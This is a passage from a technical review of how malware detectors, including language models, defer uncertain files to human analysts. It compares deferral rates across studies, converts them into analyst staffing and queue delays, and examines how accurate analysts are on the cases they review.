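Sava and colleagues also checked whether a second model could shorten the first one's queue. They tried all 56 ordered pairs using verdicts they had already collected. The best pair passed Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44 deferred programs to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which left 35 in the queue, 94.3% of them malicious. The reported scores imply that Flash correctly cleared five benign programs and flagged two malicious ones, but wrongly cleared two other malicious ones. At the invented costs, the two extra misses add 2,000, far more than the 45 saved by nine fewer reviews. The pair's gain in triage balanced accuracy, 0.005, was also smaller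 than the variation between repeated runs.

GLM 5.2's queue shrank much more, from 103 programs to 25, when Gemma 4 26B gave the second opinion, and only one more malicious program escaped detection. Judging from the scores, however, Gemma flagged about 35 of the 41 benign programs in the queue as malicious. Analysts would have had fewer files to review because many harmless ones had become false alarms. Triage balanced accuracy can't show this, because it treats deferring a benign program and flagging one as the same error.

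### One system on three datasets

EGAMA-RC, which Nti published in August 2026, sent 6.88% of samples to review and gave the right verdict on 99.86% of the rest. This average combines three public datasets with very different results:

- On CIC-MalMem-2022, which contains records of Windows memory, it sent 1.96% to review and made no mistakes on the rest.
- On BODMAS, a set of 134,435 Windows programs of which about 43% are malware, it sent 6.66% to review and was right on 99.92% of the rest.
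- On BCCC, a set of 9,623 memory records of which 88% are malware, it sent 39.96% to review and was right on 97.21% of the rest.

BCCC supplied only about 5% of the pooled samples, so it barely affected the average. A team whose files resembled BCCC would have nearly six times the review load expected from that average. A more permissive version of the system deferred none of the BCCC samples and was right 88.4% of the time, about as often as a program that called everything malware would be.

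The setting of the check for new malware families also had a large effect on the deferral rate. Before Nti adjusted it, the system sent 35.35% of samples to review, mostly because the check flagged every test sample from CIC-MalMem-2022 as possibly new.

Nti used the labels supplied with the datasets and split the samples at random, not by date. Samples from the same malware family can therefore appear in both training and testing, which makes the test easier than detecting malware that appears after training. The low review rates may therefore rise in real use.

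### Deferral rates as malware changes

*Concept drift* is change in malware and benign software that makes a trained detector less accurate. The first Transcend study (Jordaney and colleagues, 2017) simulated drift by combining two Android datasets from different sources. Barbero and colleagues later found that the malware in the study's training and test sets differed far more than malware normally does from one period to the next, scoring 697 on a standard measure of difference, against an average of 190 in their own data. Drifting apps were therefore probably much easier to recognise in the first study than in practice.

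Barbero and colleagues set a 15% deferral limit on their 2014 apps, about 10% of which were malware. This would have meant about 20 deferrals a day. The deferral rate started near that limit and rose each year over the next four years, with an average of about 26 apps deferred a day. The share of benign apps deferred stayed fairly stable, which suggests that changes in the malware caused the increase.

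The deferrals caught many errors. In two of the three versions tested, the classifier would have called every deferred malicious app benign. Another test used about 117,000 Windows programs from 2017, of which 59% were malware, each detected by at least 40 engines. When a burst of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, the system deferred more files and made no additional errors.

### Learning when to defer under drift

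In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a reinforcement-learning agent on two collections of Android apps, one from 2014 to 2018 and the other from 2021 to 2023. About 10% of the apps in each collection were malware, defined as apps that at least four VirusTotal engines detected. The researchers trained the agent on the first year of each collection, then tested it on the later years in order.

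In the simpler experiments, the agent only classified apps. Each month the system deferred the apps it was least certain about, with the number set at 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400. A separate budget, with the same five options, set how many apps were labeled for retraining. Both collections average a little over 4,000 apps a month, so the largest deferral budget was about 9% of the monthly intake.

These scores are F1 averaged over time, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the apps the detector did not defer. They come from tests on the newer collection with the more detailed of two feature sets.

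| | No deferrals | 400 deferrals a month |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| 400 new labels a month | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Retraining improved the detector itself, while deferral raised the score by excluding uncertain apps. The agent beat the best competing classifier by an average of 8.66 points across all budgets, collections and feature sets, but it trailed by 3.7 to 8.3 points on the older collection with detailed features and 400 labels a month.

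In the other experiments, the agent could defer an app as it arrived. It received a reward for deferring if its own verdict would have been wrong and a small penalty if that verdict would have been right, with a fixed deduction in either case. Misjudged malware counted about ten times as much as a misjudged benign app. If the fixed deduction is zero, these rewards make it worth deferring an apparently benign app once its chance of being malicious is above about 1%.

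This version beat the best competitor by an average of 10.90 points when both were allowed the same number of deferrals. But McFadden and colleagues' results don't show that learning when to defer is better than ranking apps by uncertainty. On the newer collection with detailed features, the agent chose to defer about 52 apps a month and scored 61.7. The simpler version deferred 50 and scored 65.1, though it had the advantage of comparing a whole month's apps before choosing which to defer.

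When its agent defers an app, DRMD uses the app's dataset label as the analyst's answer, and some versions retrain on that label. As in the L2DHF test, the simulated analyst is always right, so the agent can't learn which cases people find hard.

Retraining on deferred apps can also create a harmful loop. On the older collection with detailed features, the agent deferred about 40 apps a month and scored 66.7 when deferral had no fixed penalty. At the highest penalty, it deferred about 10 a month and scored 57.7, because fewer deferrals gave it fewer new labels and it adapted less to new malware. McFadden and colleagues largely fixed this by guaranteeing a minimum number of labels a month, however many apps the agent deferred.

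### Why a rate fixed at launch doesn't stay safe

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, evaluated sixteen combinations of classifier and confidence score over 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024. They used Android apps, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malicious if at least two engines detected it, and excluded apps that only one engine detected. Each classifier received 400 new labels a month.

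The researchers also reset each deferral threshold every month to the value that would have produced an average of 400 deferrals a month over the previous six months. This quota was 11.7% of arrivals on average, but deferral rates ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. Thirteen of the sixteen combinations fell below the quota. One likely reason is that arrivals dropped from about 5,600 to 1,700 a month, so a threshold set on busier months deferred too few apps.

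Even with monthly retraining, every method's F1 fell by between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month. In nine of the sixteen cases, F1 was lower on the apps the detector did not defer than on all the apps, because the threshold removed correct detections faster than it removed errors. Deferral helped the Transcend method most, raising its F1 by six to seven points. No method placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least certain apps, while a random choice of 400 would have included 11.7%.

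On three older Android datasets, F1 in the same framework fell much more slowly, held steady or rose, so a team can't assume that its own files will show either the faster decline or these results.

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 files a day and defers 300 at launch, including every file it can't judge reliably. A year later, there are 900 such files a day. If the detector identifies and defers them all, the queue triples. If the team holds the queue at 300, the detector must judge the other 600 itself. If 5% of those are malicious and it clears them, it misses 30 malicious files a day that it would have deferred at launch.

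The queue may also stay short because the detector is confident and wrong, so a stable queue is poor evidence that the detector still works. One of the scores that Herzog and colleagues tested measures how far an app lies from typical members of its class. Among the 1% of verdicts with the highest confidence by that score, 16.8% were wrong, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% across all verdicts.

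### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Test | Files and period | Malware share | Label source | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sava and colleagues | 600 Windows programs, not ordered by date | 50% | VirusTotal: none, or at least 10 detections | 7.3% and 41.0% for the two models above |
| Nti | Three datasets, split at random | 43% in BODMAS, 88% in BCCC | Supplied with the datasets | 2.0%, 6.7% and 40.0% |
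| Barbero and colleagues | Android apps, 2015–2018 | About 10% | VirusTotal: at least 4 detections | Near 15% at first, then rising |
| McFadden and colleagues | Android apps, 2015–2018 and 2022–2023 | About 10% | VirusTotal: at least 4 detections | 0 to 400 a month by budget, 4 to 957 by the agent's choice |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android apps, July 2022 to December 2024 | About 10% | VirusTotal: none, or at least 2 detections | 8.9% to 23.6% |

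Deferral rates can vary widely with the dataset, so this table does not show that EGAMA-RC needs fewer analysts than TRIAGE-CPG with DeepSeek V4 Pro. EGAMA-RC deferred 20 times as large a share of one dataset as of another. The information a detector receives can matter just as much. On McFadden and colleagues' newer collection, their agent deferred about 52 apps a month with the detailed features and 534 with a smaller set. The confidence score also affects the rate. Herzog and colleagues applied two scores to identical predictions from one classifier and got deferral rates of 12.7% and 23.6%.

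Labels and dates can also change the measured accuracy. The last two studies both tested DRMD with 400 new labels a month, on apps from versions of the same dataset. Without deferrals, its average F1 was 77.5 in McFadden and colleagues' test and 43.5 in Herzog and colleagues'. The later test counted apps with only two or three detections as malware and continued for another year. Neither study isolates how much each change contributed, but a deferral rate that looked acceptable with an F1 of 77.5 might not with an F1 of 43.5.

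Even on identical files, a low deferral rate can result from good judgement or from overconfidence. To compare two detectors, a team can run both on the same recent files from its own intake and adjust their thresholds until both have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate. The detector that then defers fewer files to analysts needs less human work.

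## Turning a deferral rate into analyst hours

A team can turn a deferral rate into a staffing estimate with one line of arithmetic:

analysts per day = files per day × deferral rate × minutes per case ÷ (60 × productive hours per analyst)

Suppose a team receives 10,000 files a day, 1% of them malicious. A review takes 15 minutes on average, and each analyst has six productive hours in a shift. In the test by Sava and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred 7.3% of Windows programs. Putting that rate directly into the formula gives 733 reviews, 183 hours and 31 analysts a day. These figures are about three times too high, because half of the test programs were malicious, compared with 1% of the team's files.

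### Correcting for the base rate

A deferral rate is the average of two other rates, weighted by the mix of files. If b is the base rate, and the detector defers a share m of malicious files and a share n of benign ones, then:

deferral rate = b × m + (1 − b) × n

malicious share of the queue = b × m ÷ deferral rate

Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred 37 of 300 malicious programs (12.3%) and 7 of 300 benign ones (2.3%). If 1% of programs were malicious, its overall deferral rate would fall to 2.4%, and the malicious share of the programs it defers would fall from 84% to 5%. The table applies the same correction to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

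| Per 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 243 | 4,557 |
| Malicious share of the queue | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Review time | 61 hours | 1,139 hours |
| Analysts | 10 | 190 |
| Malicious files cleared unseen | 23 | 3 |
| Flagged as malicious | 461 | 2,139 |
| Malicious share of the flagged files | 14% | 3% |
| Analysts if they also confirm flags | 29 | 279 |

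For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correction instead raises the deferral rate, from 41.0% to 45.6%, because the model deferred benign programs more often than malicious ones. A team therefore can't correct a balanced test's result by a fixed amount, and needs separate deferral rates for benign and malicious programs.

Choosing DeepSeek V4 Pro would require about 180 more analysts and stop about 19 more malicious files a day from being cleared without an analyst seeing them. That is about 56 hours of review for each of those files, even if the analysts never make a mistake.

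Flags can require more labour than deferrals. If the pipeline blocks every program Gemini 3.1 Pro flags, it blocks 396 harmless programs a day. The team needs 19 more analysts if they are to confirm each flag before the program is blocked.

These estimates are imprecise because Gemini 3.1 Pro's deferral rate for benign files is based on only seven deferrals. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 4.7%, so the team might need anywhere from 5 to 20 analysts. Running the detector on 5,000 benign files from the team's own intake would narrow the estimate to within about two analysts.

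### How long a review takes

The most useful published analysis times come from Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018), in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*. They studied the Windows programs that a large security company collected in one day, and had six of its malware analysts judge random samples of the files that automated tools couldn't settle. The analysts had antivirus results and sandbox reports, and took between 30 seconds and 90 minutes per file. At their average pace of 2.25 minutes per file, a quick look at 24,000 such files would take 900 hours.

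That average leaves out further work on files that a quick look didn't settle. The combined results for each group suggest that about 5,000 of the 24,000 files needed deeper analysis. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest an hour for each, which they think is probably too low. The extra 5,000 hours bring the average to about 15 minutes per file, the figure used in this example.

The staffing estimate depends heavily on those deeper cases. If a quick look settled every case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's queue would take nine hours a day, less than two analysts' work. If each deeper case took four hours instead of one, the average case would take 52 minutes and the team would need 35 analysts.

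Quick verdicts took a similar time in *GView* (Zaharia, Mutu and colleagues, 2024), which timed analysts on 100 Windows programs. With a static analysis tool, the average ranged from 0.5 minutes for senior analysts to 2.7 for juniors. With a sandbox, it ranged from 7.8 to 9.5 minutes, but about 7.5 of those were spent running the program, and an analyst can do other work during that time. The researchers built the static tool, and three of the four worked for the antivirus company Bitdefender.

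Working out everything a program does takes far longer. According to *Unveiling Zeus* (2013), experts can need more than 10 hours to characterise an unfamiliar sample by hand. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) gives rough estimates of three to six days by hand for each of three Linux samples, and two to four days with help from the language models of early 2025. Basic triage and exhaustive analysis are both called "malware analysis", and one analyst interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues did the first on some samples and the second on others.

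Six productive hours may also be optimistic. When Botacin (2024) surveyed 21 professional malware analysts, only three analysed malware full time. The formula gives the number of people on shift, not on the payroll. To fill ten seats every day of the year, an employer needs about 17 people if each works 220 days.

### How many files reach people in antivirus laboratories

On the day that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied, the company collected more than a million files, of which 172,612 were Windows programs. Automated filtering left 26,192 of these (15%) for people to analyze. At 15 minutes per file, this would take about 1,090 analysts a day. The researchers designed the filtering for their study and chose a busy day, so the 15% isn't the company's normal deferral rate.

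The other figures are less detailed and come from vendors describing their own work. Only one of them, Doctor Web's 5% to 7%, is a share of intake. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files detected a day, 7% more than the year before, but not how many a person examined. Kaspersky's *Number of the month* (2011) reports that the company had already automated most of the work. People still handled the trickiest samples, investigated botnets and targeted attacks, and checked for false positives.

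Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* mentions nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's automated tools could classify and that were awaiting expert review. It doesn't give the period over which the files accumulated, so the count can't be converted into a daily rate.

Both queues contained a much higher share of malware than the 5% in the worked example. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimate that 63% to 72% of their leftover files were benign, so about a third were malicious. The error rates Microsoft published from testing an AI agent on its 4,000 files imply that more than half were malicious.

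One reason is that a laboratory's intake can be mostly malware. About 69% of the Windows programs in the one-day collection belonged to known malware families. If 70% of the 10,000 files in the example were malicious, Gemini 3.1 Pro would defer 933 files, enough work for 39 analysts, and clear nearly 1,600 malicious ones. A laboratory that buys malware feeds and a company that checks its employees' downloads therefore need separate estimates, even if they use the same detector.

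### Why delays grow before the team is full

Ten analysts with six hours each can review 240 files a day, but Gemini 3.1 Pro defers 243, so the backlog grows by about three files daily.

Delays become a problem even when the team can keep up on average. *Utilisation* is the work that arrives divided by the work the analysts can do. For a single analyst, if files arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

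average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 15-minute reviews, the wait is one hour at 80% utilisation, two and a quarter hours at 90% and nearly five hours at 95%. An analyst who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at two. A queue shrinks only when analysts have spare time, and they have half as much at 95% as at 90%.

A team that shares one queue does better, because whoever is free takes the next file. Under the same assumptions, the worked example gives these long-run averages:

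| Analysts | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101% | Grows without limit |
| 11 | 92% | 13 minutes |
| 12 | 84% | 4 minutes |

These waits count only working hours, so a file that arrives overnight also waits until morning. With 11 analysts, a lasting 7% rise in deferrals, from 243 to 260 a day, would increase the average wait from 13 minutes to 85. A team that plans for 85% utilisation should divide its staffing estimate by 0.85, which raises it from ten analysts to twelve.

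A single burst can take weeks to clear. If a new malware campaign adds 500 deferred files in one day, it creates 125 hours of extra work. Twelve analysts have about 11 spare hours a day between them, so they need 11 working days to catch up, while eleven analysts need 24. If the team of twelve works through the files in order, a file that arrives just after the burst waits nearly two working days.

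Intake varies widely from week to week. The company in the one-day study collected 8.7 million files in one week of the same year and 4.7 million three weeks later. A team that staffs for the average week will be short of analysts for much of the year.

### What teams do when the queue overflows

The team can defer a narrower band of scores, which leaves more of the uncertain files to the detector. It can also review each file less thoroughly. Cutting the average review from 15 minutes to 10 raises the capacity of ten analysts from 240 files a day to 360. But in the estimate above, about 85% of the hours went to the fifth of files that needed deeper analysis, so nearly all the time saved has to come from these hard cases, which are the main reason for having analysts.

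Some teams drop the oldest cases instead. If nobody blocks the dropped files, this has the same effect as clearing them, but they are much more likely to be malicious than the files the detector cleared. In the worked example, about 5% of deferred files are malicious, compared with 0.24% of the files that Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared, so dropping 100 cases lets about five malicious files through. The team should at least record dropped files as "expired" and not "benign", so that they don't disappear from its estimate of missed malware or enter the training data with a false label.

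Grouping similar files can save time at a lower risk. In Botacin's survey, 11 of the 21 analysts very often received variants of samples they had already analysed. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues grouped programs by their behaviour in the sandbox and had analysts check up to three from each group. The analysts' answers were consistent in 86% of the groups with more than two files. In some of the others, the software had put unrelated programs together because their behaviour was too generic. Grouping couldn't help with the 64% of leftover files that had done little or nothing in the sandbox.

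### A threshold or a daily budget

With a fixed threshold, the score that sends a file to a person stays the same, so the workload varies. A team can keep the workload constant by setting a fixed daily budget instead, but then the score a file needs to get a review varies.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) tested review budgets in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2014. They retrained their detector every week, each time after a simulated reviewer had labelled the most suspicious programs among those that neither the antivirus engines nor the detector had confidently classified as malicious. The reviewer's labels came from antivirus results dated at least eight months after each program first appeared.

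Without reviews, the detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With an average of 10 reviews a day it caught 77%, and with 80 it caught 89%. Reviews beyond that added little. An average of about 1,200 programs arrived each day, so 80 reviews covered about 7% of them. Miller and colleagues warn that a team with more training data may need more reviews to get the full benefit.

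These reviews mattered because they corrected the training data. Any unreviewed program that neither the engines nor the detector had flagged as malicious went into training as benign. A missed malicious program could therefore train the detector to clear similar ones.

When a team sets a review budget, its workload figures don't show how many files beyond that budget needed review. If the team in the worked example caps reviews at 240 a day, it reviews 240 files on the day of the burst, finishes on time and has no backlog. Its workload figures look normal, even though the detector decides the other 503 files by itself.

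With a threshold, the same burst creates a backlog. The deferral rate doesn't show this backlog because it counts a file as deferred whether or not anyone has opened it. A threshold also does not depend on how many analysts are working, unlike the adjustable workload limits that Alves and colleagues use.

A team can keep the threshold and cap the number of daily reviews. It then also needs to track how many files crossed the threshold without getting a review and how long the oldest file in the queue has waited.

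## How accurate analysts are on the cases they receive

The cost rule and the staffing estimates both assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. But deferral is worthwhile only if the analyst's verdict is enough of an improvement on the detector's to justify the review. Experts were right about 80% of the time in the best experiment on malware files, and analysts were right 83% of the time in a similar test on SOC alerts. Neither experiment used cases that a detector had deferred, which are probably harder than average.

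### A malware-sorting game

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues had 110 people judge the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 benign. Most of the 38 experts worked in the security industry. The 72 novices were students and beginners from hacking competitions, all with some background in malware analysis.

The players judged each program from a report that began blank:

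1. The player chose from 15 kinds of evidence, such as the program's network traffic, the files it changed or its digital signature.
2. Each kind that contained anything cost one of the 20 points available for that program.
3. The player called the program benign or malicious. A wrong answer scored nothing, and "uncertain" wasn't an option.

Players had an hour in total, or three minutes per program.

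| Average per player | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts out of 20 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Time for all 20 programs | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Kinds of evidence opened per program | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Random guessing would have scored 10 on average, and nobody got all 20 right. The experts opened no more evidence than the novices, but they read it faster and judged it better. The experts' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their years of experience, although the five with more than ten years made only two or three mistakes each.

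On average, experts mistook 1.7 of the 11 malicious programs (15%) for benign and 2.3 of the 9 benign ones (26%) for malicious. Aonzo and colleagues point out that an analyst must rule out every sign of malice to call a program benign, and plenty of ordinary software behaves oddly. The higher error rate on benign programs matters because most deferred files can be benign. In the staffing example, Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred about 12 malicious files and 231 benign ones a day. Analysts with these error rates would catch 10 of the malicious files but also block 59 of the benign ones.

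Experts were also poor at knowing when they might be wrong. On average, they reported being unsure of 3.6 answers, close to the 4.0 they got wrong, but about half of them got more answers wrong than they doubted. A team that lets analysts escalate the cases they are unsure of will therefore still miss some of the analysts' errors.

Analysts could be more or less accurate in real triage than players were in the game. The scoring discouraged players from looking at more evidence, while an analyst at work can spend longer or take the program apart. But the researchers made sure that every report in the game contained enough evidence for a correct verdict, and real sandbox reports often don't.

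### Where people and classifiers disagreed

The researchers also trained two classifiers on 21,944 reports and gave them the same 20 programs. A random forest got 17 right and a neural network 16, about the same as the average expert. These results are too old to show whether an expert would beat a current detector. The malware in the training data dated from 2018 to 2020, and unlike the language models that Sava and colleagues tested in 2026, neither classifier could read a program's code.

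People and classifiers relied on different evidence. Experts most often opened network traffic, antivirus results, processes, file activity and the signature. Both classifiers, which had no access to antivirus results, gave the most weight to the file's "resources", the icons, menus and other data stored inside it. Experts opened these least. Resources can be informative, because malware often hides another program there, but experts could usually do without them. Of those who correctly identified one such sample, 96% hadn't looked at its resources.

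Aonzo and colleagues suggest that classifiers struggle with behavioural records because the records have so many gaps. At least one kind of behaviour was missing from 83% of the reports. People can also use outside knowledge. Both classifiers missed a piece of adware that contacted a malicious web domain, and every expert who caught it had looked at its network traffic.

When the researchers gave retrained classifiers only the evidence that the top five experts had opened, the classifiers got 3 or 4 of 8 programs right in one version of the test and 5 of 13 in another, while the experts had got them all right. But the comparison included only the best experts, and the software filled in the unopened evidence with the most common values in the training data. The test mainly shows that these classifiers performed badly when data was missing.

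More than half the experts misjudged three programs: a virus that infects other files, a component of the video game *Fallout 4*, and a harmless shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes much as spyware does. The two classifiers got five of their six verdicts on these programs right. But both flagged WinDirStat, a harmless disk-usage viewer that most experts cleared. An analyst who is no more accurate than the detector overall can therefore still improve the result if the pipeline sends them the files that analysts judge more accurately than the detector does.

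Four of the 20 reports included antivirus results, and two of these were misleading. Among the players who looked at them:

- With five false detections on WinDirStat, 82% of experts and 33% of novices still called it benign.
- With no detections on a repacked piece of spyware, all 28 experts and 80% of novices still caught it.

Aonzo and colleagues conclude that analysts watch for missed malware but tend to believe a positive detection. The evidence for this is weak among experts, because about a third of those who had not seen the false detections called WinDirStat malicious, a higher share than among those who had seen them.

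### Alerts in a working SOC

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on alerts from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The six cases covered 24 alerts and nearly 35,000 logged events. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI and no help from colleagues. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why.

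| Case | Recorded answer | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check, with 31,518 events | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic mistaken for an attack | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
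| Malicious script, quarantined | Real | 10 | 4 |

Sixty of the 72 verdicts were correct. On the two real threats, analysts gave 19 correct verdicts out of 24, with four misses and one blank.

The researchers had rated the connectivity check as trivial and the Wi-Fi case as harder, yet analysts did equally well on both. The researchers think scattered clues and large volumes of events made cases difficult. That is plausible, but with 12 people per case, the gap between 9 and 12 correct verdicts could be due to chance.

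The analysts' written reasons were much worse than their verdicts. A reason generally counted as valid if it showed an understanding of why the alert had occurred or would be useful to another analyst. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a valid reason by the paper's main count, although its case-by-case figures add up to 23. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developer traffic, but only one could explain it. Some confirmed that they had relied on a feeling that it looked normal.

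Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote, since they were in a hurry and may have had little practice explaining verdicts. But with only two possible answers, some correct verdicts will be lucky guesses, and a colleague can't tell which ones were guesses from a note that says the activity looks normal. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted good explanations. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the company's database of its machines. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database.

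Analysts may be more accurate when they have more time. Moosmann and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 right. Those analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert while thinking aloud, compared with about five minutes per case in the newer study.

### How analysts reach a verdict

Studies of working methods suggest where some of these errors come from, although they don't measure accuracy.

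Malware analysts tend to run a sample early. In interviews by Yong Wong and colleagues, the most common workflow began with an optional look at the text inside the file, followed by a run in a controlled environment. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2020) found that reverse engineers in general rely mostly on static analysis and run the program later. Reading code this way is slow. In the *RE-mind* study (2022), 72 people spent 16,325 minutes reverse-engineering two unknown programs, an average of nearly four hours per person.

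Running a sample can lead analysts to miss malware or to raise false alarms. Some malware does nothing when it detects an analysis system, and 15 of the 21 analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed ran samples for less than five minutes. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues call analyzing such evasive samples "a daunting challenge" in *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*. Windows and ordinary applications also produce a lot of activity during a run. One interviewee warned that analysts need to know what this normal activity looks like, and that it "can trick people a lot". That could account for some of the false alarms in the malware game.

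Analysts also run short of skill and time. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, asked 21 professionals how often they struggled with three difficult tasks. The hardest was finding the conditions that trigger a sample's malicious behaviour. On average, they roughly estimated that they lacked the skill for this in 45% of samples and the time in 56%. All of them did more than one run on a sample at least some of the time, but only five always did. One liked automation but rechecked everything it produced.

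*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of how analysts investigate SOC alerts. Five interns with about three months' experience thought aloud while carrying out 400 investigations. They checked the behaviour of the affected machine in 97% of investigations, but what the detection rule was meant to catch in only 53% and related alerts in 48%. The order of steps varied widely. In one investigation, an analyst went back and forth between the logs and checks on internet addresses eight times.

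The researchers then built a checklist into the alert screen and tested it with four other interns. These interns checked the rule in every investigation and related alerts in 89% of them, and they needed fewer steps on real attacks. The researchers didn't measure whether the interns' verdicts improved. But Kersten and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which following the same sequence raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%. That would raise an analyst's accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example.

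### The deferral band with an imperfect reviewer

As before, let p be the probability that a file is malicious, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review. Now suppose the reviewer clears a share x of malicious files and flags a share y of benign ones. The expected cost of deferring a file is no longer just R:

R + p × x × M + (1 − p) × y × F

Deferring is cheaper than clearing when this is less than p × M, and cheaper than flagging when it is less than (1 − p) × F. Solving for p gives the new band:

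(R + yF) / ((1 − x)M + yF) < p < ((1 − y)F − R) / ((1 − y)F + xM)

At the earlier costs of 1,000 for missed malware, 100 for a false alarm and 5 for a review, deferring a file has an expected cost of 15 + 190p, where p is the probability that the file is malware. This assumes the reviewer misses 20% of malware and wrongly flags 10% of benign files.

- It beats clearing when 15 + 190p < 1,000p, so p must be above 15/810, or about 0.019.
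- It beats flagging when 15 + 190p < 100 − 100p, so p must be below 85/290, or about 0.29.

With a perfect reviewer, the band ran from 0.005 to 0.95.

| Probability of malware | Clear | Flag | Defer to this reviewer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 99 | 16.9 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 50 | 95 | 24.5 | Defer |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 110 | Flag |
| 0.816 | 816 | 18.4 | 170 | Flag |

The upper edge drops so far because the reviewer misses some malware. If the reviewer clears a file with a p of 0.5, it still has an 18% chance of being malicious, and at these costs the pipeline should block anything above about 9%. The file should stay blocked whatever the reviewer decides, so the review is wasted. The lower edge rises mainly because of false alarms. When malware is very rare, most of the files the reviewer flags are harmless.

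With the experts' error rates from the malware game, the deferral band would run from about 0.035 to 0.30. If 2% of incoming files are malicious, the pipeline should then clear a file it has no evidence about, whereas the perfect-reviewer rule would defer it. These formulas also hold only if the reviewer is equally accurate at every value of p. A team should therefore measure its analysts' error rates on deferred files, separately for malicious and benign ones.

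Tests that treat the human label as always right overstate performance most for the detectors that defer the most. In the test by Sava and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a triage recall of 0.967, counting every deferred malicious program as caught. If the reviewer misses 20% of those programs, recall drops to 0.894. Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred far fewer, and its recall drops only from 0.773 to 0.749. On the 600 test programs, the reviewer's mistakes raise DeepSeek's total cost from about 18,000 to 41,000, and Gemini's from about 69,000 to 77,000. DeepSeek's total is still lower on this half-malicious set, but its lead shrinks from about 51,000 to 36,000.

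The L2DHF and DRMD tests, whose simulated analysts were also always right, may overstate the benefit of deferral in the same way.

### Antivirus consensus and analysts' verdicts as labels

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct answers, which malware researchers often take from antivirus engines, using different cut-offs. Aonzo and colleagues trained their classifiers on malware that more than 21 engines had detected, while Barbero and colleagues required four detections and Herzog and colleagues two. In the malware game, WinDirStat had five detections, so it would have counted as malware under either of the lower cut-offs. The repacked spyware had none, so it would have counted as benign, and an analyst who caught it would have been marked wrong. The researchers had altered both sets of results to imitate mistakes that antivirus engines do make.

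A high cut-off avoids many of these errors, but only by excluding the disputed files that analysts probably see often. Waiting for the engines to update their verdicts, as Miller and colleagues did, also reduces errors, but a team can't wait months to decide whether to block a file.

When malware is rare, most of the files an analyst labels malicious can be benign. In the staffing example, 12 of the 243 deferred files are malicious. The reviewer who misses 20% of malicious files and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones would label about 33 files malicious, and 23 of those would be benign. A perfect detector scored against these labels would appear to catch only 30% of the malware.

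Asking several analysts helps if they make different mistakes. If three such reviewers made their errors independently, a majority vote would miss about 10% of malware and wrongly flag about 3% of benign files. But analysts often make the same mistakes. A majority vote of all 38 experts in the malware game would have scored 17 out of 20, because most experts misjudged each of the other three programs.

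Moosmann and colleagues confirmed each case against the SOC's incident records, but the correct verdict on the Windows connectivity check is still doubtful. Their main table lists it as a false alarm, while a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts gave 54 correct verdicts instead of 60, and their accuracy was 75%.

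A team building its own test set should record the source and date of each label and have someone examine disputed files in depth. If that examination is inconclusive, "unresolved" is a more accurate label than the majority verdict.

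## How volume, rarity and fatigue affect review

The error rates in the previous section came from short exercises with a fixed set of cases. In daily work, analysts may face hundreds of cases, nearly all of them harmless, and the resulting problems are usually called "alert fatigue". The term covers at least four effects that need different remedies. For example, hiring more analysts relieves an overloaded queue but doesn't change how rare malware is.

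| Effect | Mechanism | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Each case gets less time, so analysts skip checks or never open the case | Accuracy recovers when the same people get more time for similar cases |
| Vigilance decline | Sustained attention weakens during a watch | Accuracy falls with time since the last break, at a constant pace and mix of cases |
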